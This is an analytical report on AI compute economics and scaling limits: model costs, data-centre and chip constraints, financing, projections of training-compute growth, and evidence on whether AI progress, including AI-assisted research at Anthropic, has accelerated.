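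Other businesses switched to Chinese models. NPR reported on start-ups that did so to cut costs (Ruwitch (2026), in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*), and PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) relays a Financial Times warning that OpenAI and Anthropic could grow more slowly as customers try to control costs. According to an extract in DSHR's Blog (2026), Bloomberg and the testing company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but the costs differed greatly. Paying for the most expensive model makes little sense for a job that nearly every leading model can do, though the test is weaker evidence about work that only the best models can manage.

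This shift is towards cheaper models, not smaller ones. O'Brien names Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as the cheap alternatives, and both families include models in Lambert and Brand's largest size class. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which helps keep its price low.

The lowest price per token also doesn't always give the lowest bill. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the most expensive models per token in July 2026, but Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, judged it the best value for business use, at about $2.56 for a typical task. Failed attempts are one reason this can happen. If a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs $3.33. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $2.22 per success, and its user spends less time checking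 bad work. Anthropic has also made its top models cheaper to use. Rijo reports that, according to the company's stock-market filing, Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5.

Cost-cutting had not reduced Anthropic's total sales by autumn 2026. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), its growth was slowing but still very high in October, months after complaints about large bills began, and more than 80% of its revenue came from models no more than six months old. It had 11,900 customers who spent more than $100,000. Customers evidently still move quickly to new models, which gives developers a strong reason to keep improving them. But a new model can be better without being larger, so these sales figures are evidence of demand for more capable models and only indirect evidence of demand for larger ones.

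### Preference or constraint?

People really prefer small models only if they would choose them over larger ones that cost the same, ran as fast and fitted on the same hardware. Very little of the evidence shows this. Lohn mostly attributed the popularity of the smallest LLaMA to practical constraints. It ran on a single graphics chip, while the larger versions usually needed several, which made them more complicated, more expensive and sometimes slower.

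Memory explains much of this. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes and the 65-billion-parameter version takes up 130. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and most home computers have far less. The larger gpt-oss model, by contrast, stores most of its parameters in about half a byte each, so its 120 billion parameters take up roughly 60 gigabytes and fit on one H100. That is probably one reason the smaller gpt-oss model leads it by so little in downloads, although the gpt-oss models also differ from the LLaMA models in other ways.

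Speed can matter as much as price. An analyst told TechTarget in April 2025 that customers wanted quick responses as they began using models for near-real-time tasks. A programmer waiting for suggestions while typing may get more from a fast model that is usually right than from a slow one that is right slightly more often.

For some tasks, though, a small model is enough. Lohn gives the example of translation, where there is often too little text in a language to make a larger model worth training. Small models are also enough for sorting emails and recognising names in documents, because they already do both almost perfectly. Users would gain almost nothing from more parameters on these tasks, even if the parameters were free. Such tasks may well account for most model downloads, but companies never built the largest models for them.

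### Does "small" still mean what it did?

Lohn drew the line between small and large models at about a billion parameters, partly because much larger models often did not fit on one chip. Two years later, Aubakirova and colleagues counted all models under 15 billion parameters as small. The most popular models in the 1–5 billion and 7–9 billion classes are large by Lohn's standard, so users have moved to larger models, but by the newer standard they are still choosing small ones.

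Hardware limits have also loosened because developers store parameters with fewer bits, a technique called quantization. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of Hugging Face downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. At four bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, slightly less than the smallest LLaMA did in its original form. In November 2026, Willison ran a Qwen model of that size on a laptop.

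Mixture-of-experts models make "smaller" even harder to define. DeepSeek-R1 has ten times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while LLaMA uses all 65 billion. DeepSeek-R1 therefore needs far more memory but less computation per token. A person with one graphics chip would consider it enormous, but a cloud company serving thousands of customers at once might find it cheaper to run than LLaMA.

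Small models have also become much more capable. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 mini matched or beat GPT-4o on many tests at 83% lower cost, less than a year after GPT-4o's release. Customers in 2025 could therefore get most of a 2024 flagship's abilities from a budget model. They gave up much less capability by choosing it than users of the smallest LLaMA did in 2023.

A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Llama 3.1 8B, whose Instruct version is the most downloaded model in its size class, is small enough to run on a single chip, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took 7×10^23 FLOP, more than twice the training compute of GPT-3, which had over 20 times as many parameters.

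## How long can training compute keep growing this fast?

Training compute could keep growing at close to 5× per year into 2027, but probably not until 2030 unless AI starts to earn enough to pay for training runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI writes on its dashboard that the trends behind AI progress appear set to continue through 2030, but in two essays on its site, some of its researchers expect a slowdown sooner. The rough estimates for 2026 models suggest that growth may already be closer to 3× or 4× per year.

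### What 5× per year costs

A developer can get more training compute by spending more or by getting more computation for each dollar:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar

At Epoch AI's rates, spending grows 3.5× per year and computation per dollar grows 1.49×, so training compute grows about 5.2× per year. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

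The table starts with a training run that cost $500 million in mid-2025, about as much as Grok 4's, and extends both trends. In the last column, budgets stop growing in mid-2027 and only chips keep improving.

| Middle of the year | Cost at 3.5× per year | FLOP at 5× per year | FLOP if budgets freeze in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | 5×10^26 | |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion | 2.5×10^27 | |
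| 2027 | $6 billion | 1.3×10^28 | 1.3×10^28 |
| 2028 | $21 billion | 6×10^28 | 1.9×10^28 |
| 2029 | $75 billion | 3×10^29 | 2.8×10^28 |
| 2030 | $260 billion | 1.6×10^30 | 4×10^28 |

If training budgets stopped growing, the largest run of 2030 would use about one thirty-eighth of the compute that the trend predicts, and a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years instead of 17 months. Budget growth is more likely to slow than to stop. If budgets grew 2.4× per year, the long-run rate since 2016, the largest run of 2030 would cost about $40 billion and training compute would grow about 3.6× per year.

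These sums cover only the chip time a run uses, but somebody has to buy the whole cluster first. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). That is $35,000 per chip, compared with about $13,000 to rent a chip for nine months at $2 an hour. At the same ratio, a $260 billion run would need about $700 billion of hardware if it lasted nine months, and more if it were shorter. The hardware cost of leading supercomputers has grown only 1.9× per year. At that rate, the most powerful one would cost $200 billion by June 2030.

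Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes a projection of the same order. If current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, a growth rate of 4× per year. Epoch AI thinks this investment could be justified if AI can automate a significant share of the economy's work.

### The 2022 comparison with US GDP

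Lohn and Musser made an earlier projection of this kind by extending OpenAI's 2018 trend line for training compute and pricing it at Google's rental rate for its AI chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. On that trend, a single model would have cost as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. By October 2024 the cost would have passed $450 billion, the modern equivalent of a year's spending on the Apollo programme, and by June 2026 it would have passed US GDP.

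Cheaper computing hardly changed the result. The cost would pass GDP in November 2026 if computation per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Training compute in OpenAI's trend doubled every 3.4 months, so each halving of the price of computing delayed any given cost by only 3.4 months.

OpenAI's trend broke well before any of these dates, and even Grok 4 cost only about a seventh as much as the National Ignition Facility. At today's slower trend, a cost of $500 million growing 3.5× per year would reach US GDP in about 2034. Projections like this show that a trend must end, but it can end long before the cost becomes absurd.

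Lohn and Musser also estimated that by December 2025, a model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They described a second physical limit, the traffic between processors, as arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Some experts doubted that developers could split the work across many more chips than they already used. At the time, Microsoft and Nvidia had trained Megatron-Turing NLG on 4,480 GPUs. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 20 times as many, so this second limit was much less firm than it looked in 2022.

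### Longer runs

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4× per year among the largest language models since 2020, based on 38 models with known durations.

This can't continue indefinitely, because waiting has advantages. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early with the chips and methods it has, or start later with better ones. Each month of delay loses training time but makes the remaining months more productive. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms multiply the value of a given amount of compute by 3 each year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35×. The gain from waiting then balances the loss at

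12 months ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 8.6 months

Beyond a certain length, a training run would produce a worse model than a shorter run started later. On the current trend, the largest runs reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improved 6× per year, the limit would be under six months, and some developers might already have reached it.

If training time stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6× per year instead of 5×. Epoch AI attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer training, which would imply a larger drop, to about 2.9×. GPT-6 Astra may have trained for as long as six months. If so, OpenAI can increase training compute by only about another factor of 1.4 by training for longer.

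The limit is mild because developers can compensate by using more chips at once, but doing so increases demand for construction and chips.

### Larger projects take longer

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that the time between planning an AI project and using the result grows by about a year with every tenfold increase in scale. Small developers can rent chips within days, but the largest projects may depend on new power plants and chip factories.

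| Investment in computing | What takes the time | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
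| About $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Long lead times matter because investors are unsure how much revenue larger models will bring in. They prefer to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one, instead of paying for a thousandfold expansion at once. The longer each expansion takes, the longer they wait for evidence that would justify the next. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2× per year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

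The evidence since then has been mixed. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its computing budget in 2026, so its spending has grown faster than the essay assumed. Some projects have also moved faster. The essay projected that Meta's Hyperion site would be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Epoch AI later projected that it would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. xAI had already built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, and Epoch AI said lead times might grow by as little as four months per tenfold increase. But none of these projects required a new chip factory, which has the longest lead time in the table.

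The essay was about a developer's total stock of compute. Its authors thought training runs could still grow 5× per year for another one to two years if developers gave them a larger share of that stock.

### The gap in data-centre records

The largest single site sets a rough limit on how large a training run a developer can do without linking several sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× per year. The table lists some of the record holders, and its November 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's dashboard.

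| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million |
| October 2027, expected | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
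| November 2027, expected | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028, expected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

Site growth of 3.3× per year and training-time growth of 1.4× per year multiply to about 4.6× per year, which is almost the whole trend in training compute. But the site figure is uncertain, ranging from 2.3× to 5.1× when Epoch AI varied the data to reflect likely errors.

Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If SpaceXAI started a nine-month training run on all of Colossus 2 in November 2026, at 40% of peak speed, the run would finish in August 2027 with about 1.4×10^28 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, or 2.8×10^28 in 8-bit numbers. Growth of 5× per year from GPT-4 would require about 2.5×10^28 FLOP by then. A developer could therefore stay on that trend with the largest site in the world, but only by using the less precise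 8-bit numbers and giving the entire site to one model for nine months.

Epoch AI expects the record to return to its trend around the start of 2028. Even if Hyperion opens on time, growth from November 2026 to January 2028 would be only about 2.2× per year. Delays are more likely than early openings.

A developer can avoid the limit by linking several sites, but this is uncommon today, and so far developers have shown it to work only below the largest scale. Distance makes it difficult, and the chips at one site may also belong to different customers. For example, SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic.

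Electricity is the main reason to split a training run between sites. Pilz and colleagues expected it to be the main constraint on larger supercomputers, since the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year and at that rate would reach 9 gigawatts by 2030. That is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and more than any existing industrial site uses. They found the requirements for chips and money easier to meet.

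Power has stayed close to that path. Doubling each year from Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025 gives about 950 megawatts in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than New Carlisle despite using less power, because its chips are more efficient.

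### A rising share of the world's chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 but has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5× a year and world capacity grows 2.5×, the largest run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Longer training would slow that increase. GPT-6 Astra used chips equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 1.25% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world in May 2026. With annual doubling, the share would reach 10% in 2029 and 80% in 2032. The world therefore has enough chips for several more years of growth, if one company can get enough of them.

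How long training compute can keep growing this fast depends on how much of the world's computing power the leading developers already use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI therefore estimated that the three companies had 20–30% of the running total. The five best-equipped developers, which include the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

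The rest gives developers room to grow faster than the industry. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also became more efficient, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total about tripled in 2025. A developer can also take over a rival's capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

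Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two companies that start with 20% of the world's computing. If their computing grows 4× per year and the world's grows 3×, their share rises by a third each year. Counting from the end of 2025, it would double to 40% by about mid-2028 and reach roughly 80% by the end of 2030. If four or five developers grew this quickly, they would reach the limit sooner.

After that, the leading developers' computing can grow only as fast as the chip industry allows. For it to keep growing 4× per year, worldwide capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of the world economy at its present size. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

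The leading developers' plans already imply slightly slower growth. OpenAI has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power use would grow about 2.5× per year from the end of 2025, down from 3×. Final training runs could still grow faster than OpenAI's total compute for a while, since Astra used only about a seventh of the chips OpenAI had at the start of 2026. But if the company's total compute grew 2.6× per year and its largest run grew 5×, that run would need all of its chips after about three years.

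### Can developers borrow enough?

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for it, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for Google's TPU chips. Investors lend to a company created for the purpose, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips. Broadcom, which helps make the chips and profits when more of them are in use, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

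The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, so its interest rate gives some idea of how risky lenders think Anthropic itself is. They charge 8.5% on this part and 5.75% on the largest protected part, which is $24 billion. On $24 billion, that difference of 2.75 percentage points would come to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

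Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion in a similar way. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, lenders charged 7.75% interest at one site, probably because construction could run late and the support has conditions.

Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. Anthropic needed only a credible promise to pay rent and a supplier willing to back that promise, rather than enough cash to buy the equipment. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that complete data centres cost $38 billion per gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion.

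This is good evidence that developers can finance projects of about $50 billion, but weaker evidence that they could finance the $700 billion of hardware that a training run might need in 2030 to keep to the trend. Broadcom and Google can guarantee only so much debt before lenders start to worry about them too. The market for new AI debt also shrank sharply between June and September 2026, after Anthropic had arranged much of its funding.

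Smaller companies may reach a financial limit first. In an article about a panel with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information called capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. These companies have an interest in attracting investors. A shortage of capital could also limit them without yet limiting the developers that rent from them.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

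Vladimir Nesov (2025), a forum writer, argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that limits on funding will end the rapid growth, but not until the end of the decade. Nesov compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. The Abilene system would be about 160 times as fast, or growth of 3.55× per year. It would cost $22–28 billion, which is growth of 2.35× per year from the cost of the 2024 systems.

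At that pace, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending levels off, compute growth falls to the rate at which chips get cheaper, about 1.4× per year. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49× per year, that second increase would take 19 years.

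Nesov adds that text would run out at about the same time. The mixture-of-experts models that most developers now build make better use of compute but need more data. By Nesov's estimate, a very sparse model trained with 5×10^28 FLOP would ideally be trained on 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have 100 trillion tokens of good text, which they would have to use 14 times to reach that total, but research suggests that repetition works well only up to about five times. The shortage would be more likely to reduce the benefit of a larger run than to prevent it, since developers can also spend compute on video, reinforcement learning or data generated by other models.

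A commenter on the essay objected that Nesov treats the price of chips as fixed by technology, although much of it is Nvidia's profit. If spending stopped growing, Nvidia might have to cut its prices. Nesov replied that removing this profit could lower the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

Another commenter broke the growth down by physical supply instead of money: better chips (1.35×), more chips (1.65×) and a larger share of the world's chips in one training run (1.5×), together about 3.3× per year. That share must eventually stop growing. Chip production could also slow once AI has used up the spare capacity in existing factories, which another participant expected around 2028. The commenter who made the breakdown predicted later growth of about 1.56× per year, slightly faster than Nesov's 1.4× but still a severe slowdown.

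Abilene has stayed roughly on Nesov's schedule, with about 1 million H100-equivalents expected by November 2026. Nesov's 2028 system looks harder to achieve because it would have the speed of about 15 million H100s, four times what Hyperion should have in January 2028. At the usual growth rate, the largest site would reach only about 12 million by January 2029. A developer would probably have to combine several sites to build the 2028 system, so a shortage of buildings and power could slow scaling earlier than the shortage of money Nesov expects.

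### Which limit comes first?

The table shows how fast training compute would grow under each limit if developers found no way around it.

| Limit | Estimated date | Growth per year | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | May 2027, but very uncertain | 2.9–3.6× | The longest runs level off at eight or nine months |
| Size of the largest site | During 2027 | About 2.2× until January 2028 | Cedar Rapids and Hyperion open late, and nobody links large sites |
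| Developers' share of the world's chips | About 2028–2030 | About 2.5–3× | OpenAI and Anthropic grow no faster than the world total |
| Budgets | About 2029 | 1.4–1.5× | Lenders refuse large projects even with a supplier's guarantee |

Training time and site size are the first limits, but they are also the easiest to get around, because a developer can use more of the chips it already has, at one site or several. The other two limits are harder to escape because they apply to everything a developer does, including running experiments and serving customers. Longer lead times would make both of these worse, and the clearest sign would be a growing delay between announcing the largest sites and opening them.

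If growth in training compute slowed, chip rental prices would help to show whether developers were short of chips or short of money. Prices would keep rising if chips were scarce, as they did in autumn 2026, and fall if money were. A developer that had found better uses for its compute would train smaller models while its total compute kept growing, as OpenAI did in 2025.

If training compute follows the trend of 5× growth per year from GPT-4 onward, the largest run will reach 10^28 FLOP around January 2027. If no developer has trained a model with that much compute by the end of 2027, average growth since GPT-4 will have been less than 3.7× per year.

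## What does slower compute growth do to AI progress?

Slower growth in computing power would probably slow AI progress, but the size of the effect is much harder to estimate. In the main formal study of the question, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that progress would slow in proportion to compute growth. Since 2024, however, progress has sped up while the training compute of most leading models has grown slowly, and AI systems have begun to do some AI research.

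### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

The study measures progress with the "time horizon", which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. In early 2025 the best models completed nearly all tasks that take people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours.

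METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results to get the model's chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because models are more reliable on shorter tasks. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would mean a model completes four out of five tasks that take a person a month.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (3.3× per year). OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a fairly steady rate over that period.

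### How compute enters twice

Compute contributes to a model directly, through its final training run, and indirectly, through experiments that find better training methods. Whitfill and colleagues write C for training compute, E for experimental compute, and A for the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so the horizon depends on the product of the two:

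horizon = F(A × C)

where F is some function. Efficiency improves at a rate that depends on how much compute goes into experiments:

change in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant λ measures how much more experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, progress would gradually slow as researchers used up the easier ideas. If experimental compute instead grows by the same factor every year, A also settles into steady growth:

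growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth here is logarithmic, so half of 4× per year is 2× per year. Adding the direct effect of training compute gives

growth of horizon = s × [growth of C + (λ ÷ β) × growth of E]

where s measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. If final runs and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, both grow as fast as the total, and the equation simplifies to

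growth of horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

The study estimates s at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if the methods stayed the same. It takes its value for λ ÷ β, about 0.95, from earlier research on OpenAI. With these numbers, if R&D compute grew 4× per year, the horizon would grow 3.4× per year, close to the 3.3× that METR observed. If R&D compute grew only 2× per year, the horizon would grow about 1.8× per year.

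The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates will appear proportional, whatever the cause. Better models could also cause growth in compute, as well as result from it, by bringing in revenue. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a "flywheel" in which AI companies' revenue pays for more compute.

### Testing the theory on Llama and Qwen

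Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but very different amounts of training compute, so comparing them should isolate the effect of compute. If the theory is right, the horizon should follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with the same slope in both families.

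A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta gave the larger Llama models more parameters but no more training text. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

The researchers do not consider the test decisive. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The test also covers only the direct effect of training compute. It doesn't show whether more experimental compute leads to better methods, an effect that accounts for nearly half of the predicted growth.

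### A delay of up to seven years

Whitfill and colleagues projected AI progress using OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which the company's compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as under a simple extension of the old trend. It reaches that horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies.

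A slowdown delays harder goals more. Suppose the rate of progress halves at the start of 2028. A goal that the old trend would have reached in 2029 arrives in 2030, one year late. A goal due in 2033 arrives in 2038, five years late. An 80% horizon is therefore delayed more than a 50% horizon of the same length, because it always comes later and more of the wait falls in the slow period.

The delays could be longer if the flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models is real. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability increased from two years to seven years. They present the forecast mainly as an illustration, and it depends on spending plans that OpenAI can change.

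The forecast also assumes that experimental compute is the only thing that limits research. Under that assumption, even a million AI systems doing research would not speed up progress without more compute for experiments. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods, the better methods produce AI systems that are better at research, and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware.

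Adding human researchers to the theory changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× per year, halving compute growth would reduce the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation leaves out AI labour, which can grow much faster than human staff.

### Progress sped up after 2024

The main evidence against a simple link between training compute and progress comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) would take about 17 months to cover at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one.

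Scores from Epoch AI, set beside the training-compute estimates given earlier, show how loosely the two were connected in 2025.

| Model | Release | Training compute compared with GPT-4 | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1× | 126 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 17× | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 10× | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.6× | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 25× | 147 |
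| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than 10× | 150 |

OpenAI's score rose 11 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with ten times the compute and almost two years of improvements in methods. It rose another 13 points in the six months to GPT-5, which very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Time horizons also grew faster. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 6 months between the first two models and every 3.4 months between the last two. These rates depend on which models are compared, but they cast doubt on the theory's premise that growth is steady.

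The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the method. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted each trend with a line that bends once and found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and testing how well it predicted later results. For the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models worked best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines.

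A fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not emphasised these conditions in reinforcement learning. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

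### Can the theory explain the acceleration?

Counting total R&D compute instead of just training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Training compute for most of the best models grew by less than 1.6× per year in the two and a half years after GPT-4. If experimental compute grew 4× per year over the same period, the theory's equation gives progress about a third slower than if both had grown 4×. The simplified equation, which uses only R&D compute, doesn't predict an acceleration either. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose about 1.8× from 2024 to 2025. With chips improving by 49% a year, that bought roughly 2.7× as much computation, which is no faster than the long-run trend.

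Reasoning models probably explain most of the difference. The theory assumes that methods improve steadily in small steps, but developers discovered a cheap way to make existing models much better and then spent a year or more exploiting it. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which the theory leaves out. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

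Better data may also have helped. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the most likely reason. Developers were spending billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning.

The theory's central claim could still be true, because progress after 2024 might have been even faster with faster compute growth. But its forecasts can be off by a factor of two or more over one or two years, because it cannot predict when someone will find an unusually good idea. It is better suited to forecasts over a decade, where the effects of such ideas may average out.

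### Anthropic's progress doubled in speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including figures on training compute.

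The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capability index, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

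Including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos was released, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so most of its effect came from helping human researchers.

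Outside estimates of training compute seem to conflict with METR's conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3×10^25 FLOP to train and Claude Mythos 5 perhaps 1.3×10^27, a fortyfold increase in about 16 months, which would be much faster than the usual trend. METR's judgement deserves more weight because its staff saw Anthropic's own figures, while the Mythos estimate relies on a guess about the number of chips. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

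### Did AI or R&D compute cause it?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves open a larger role for the compute used in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more compute too. Otherwise they would have had more ideas than they could test. Tadepalli uses a formula that combines the two:

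speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra compute is counted.

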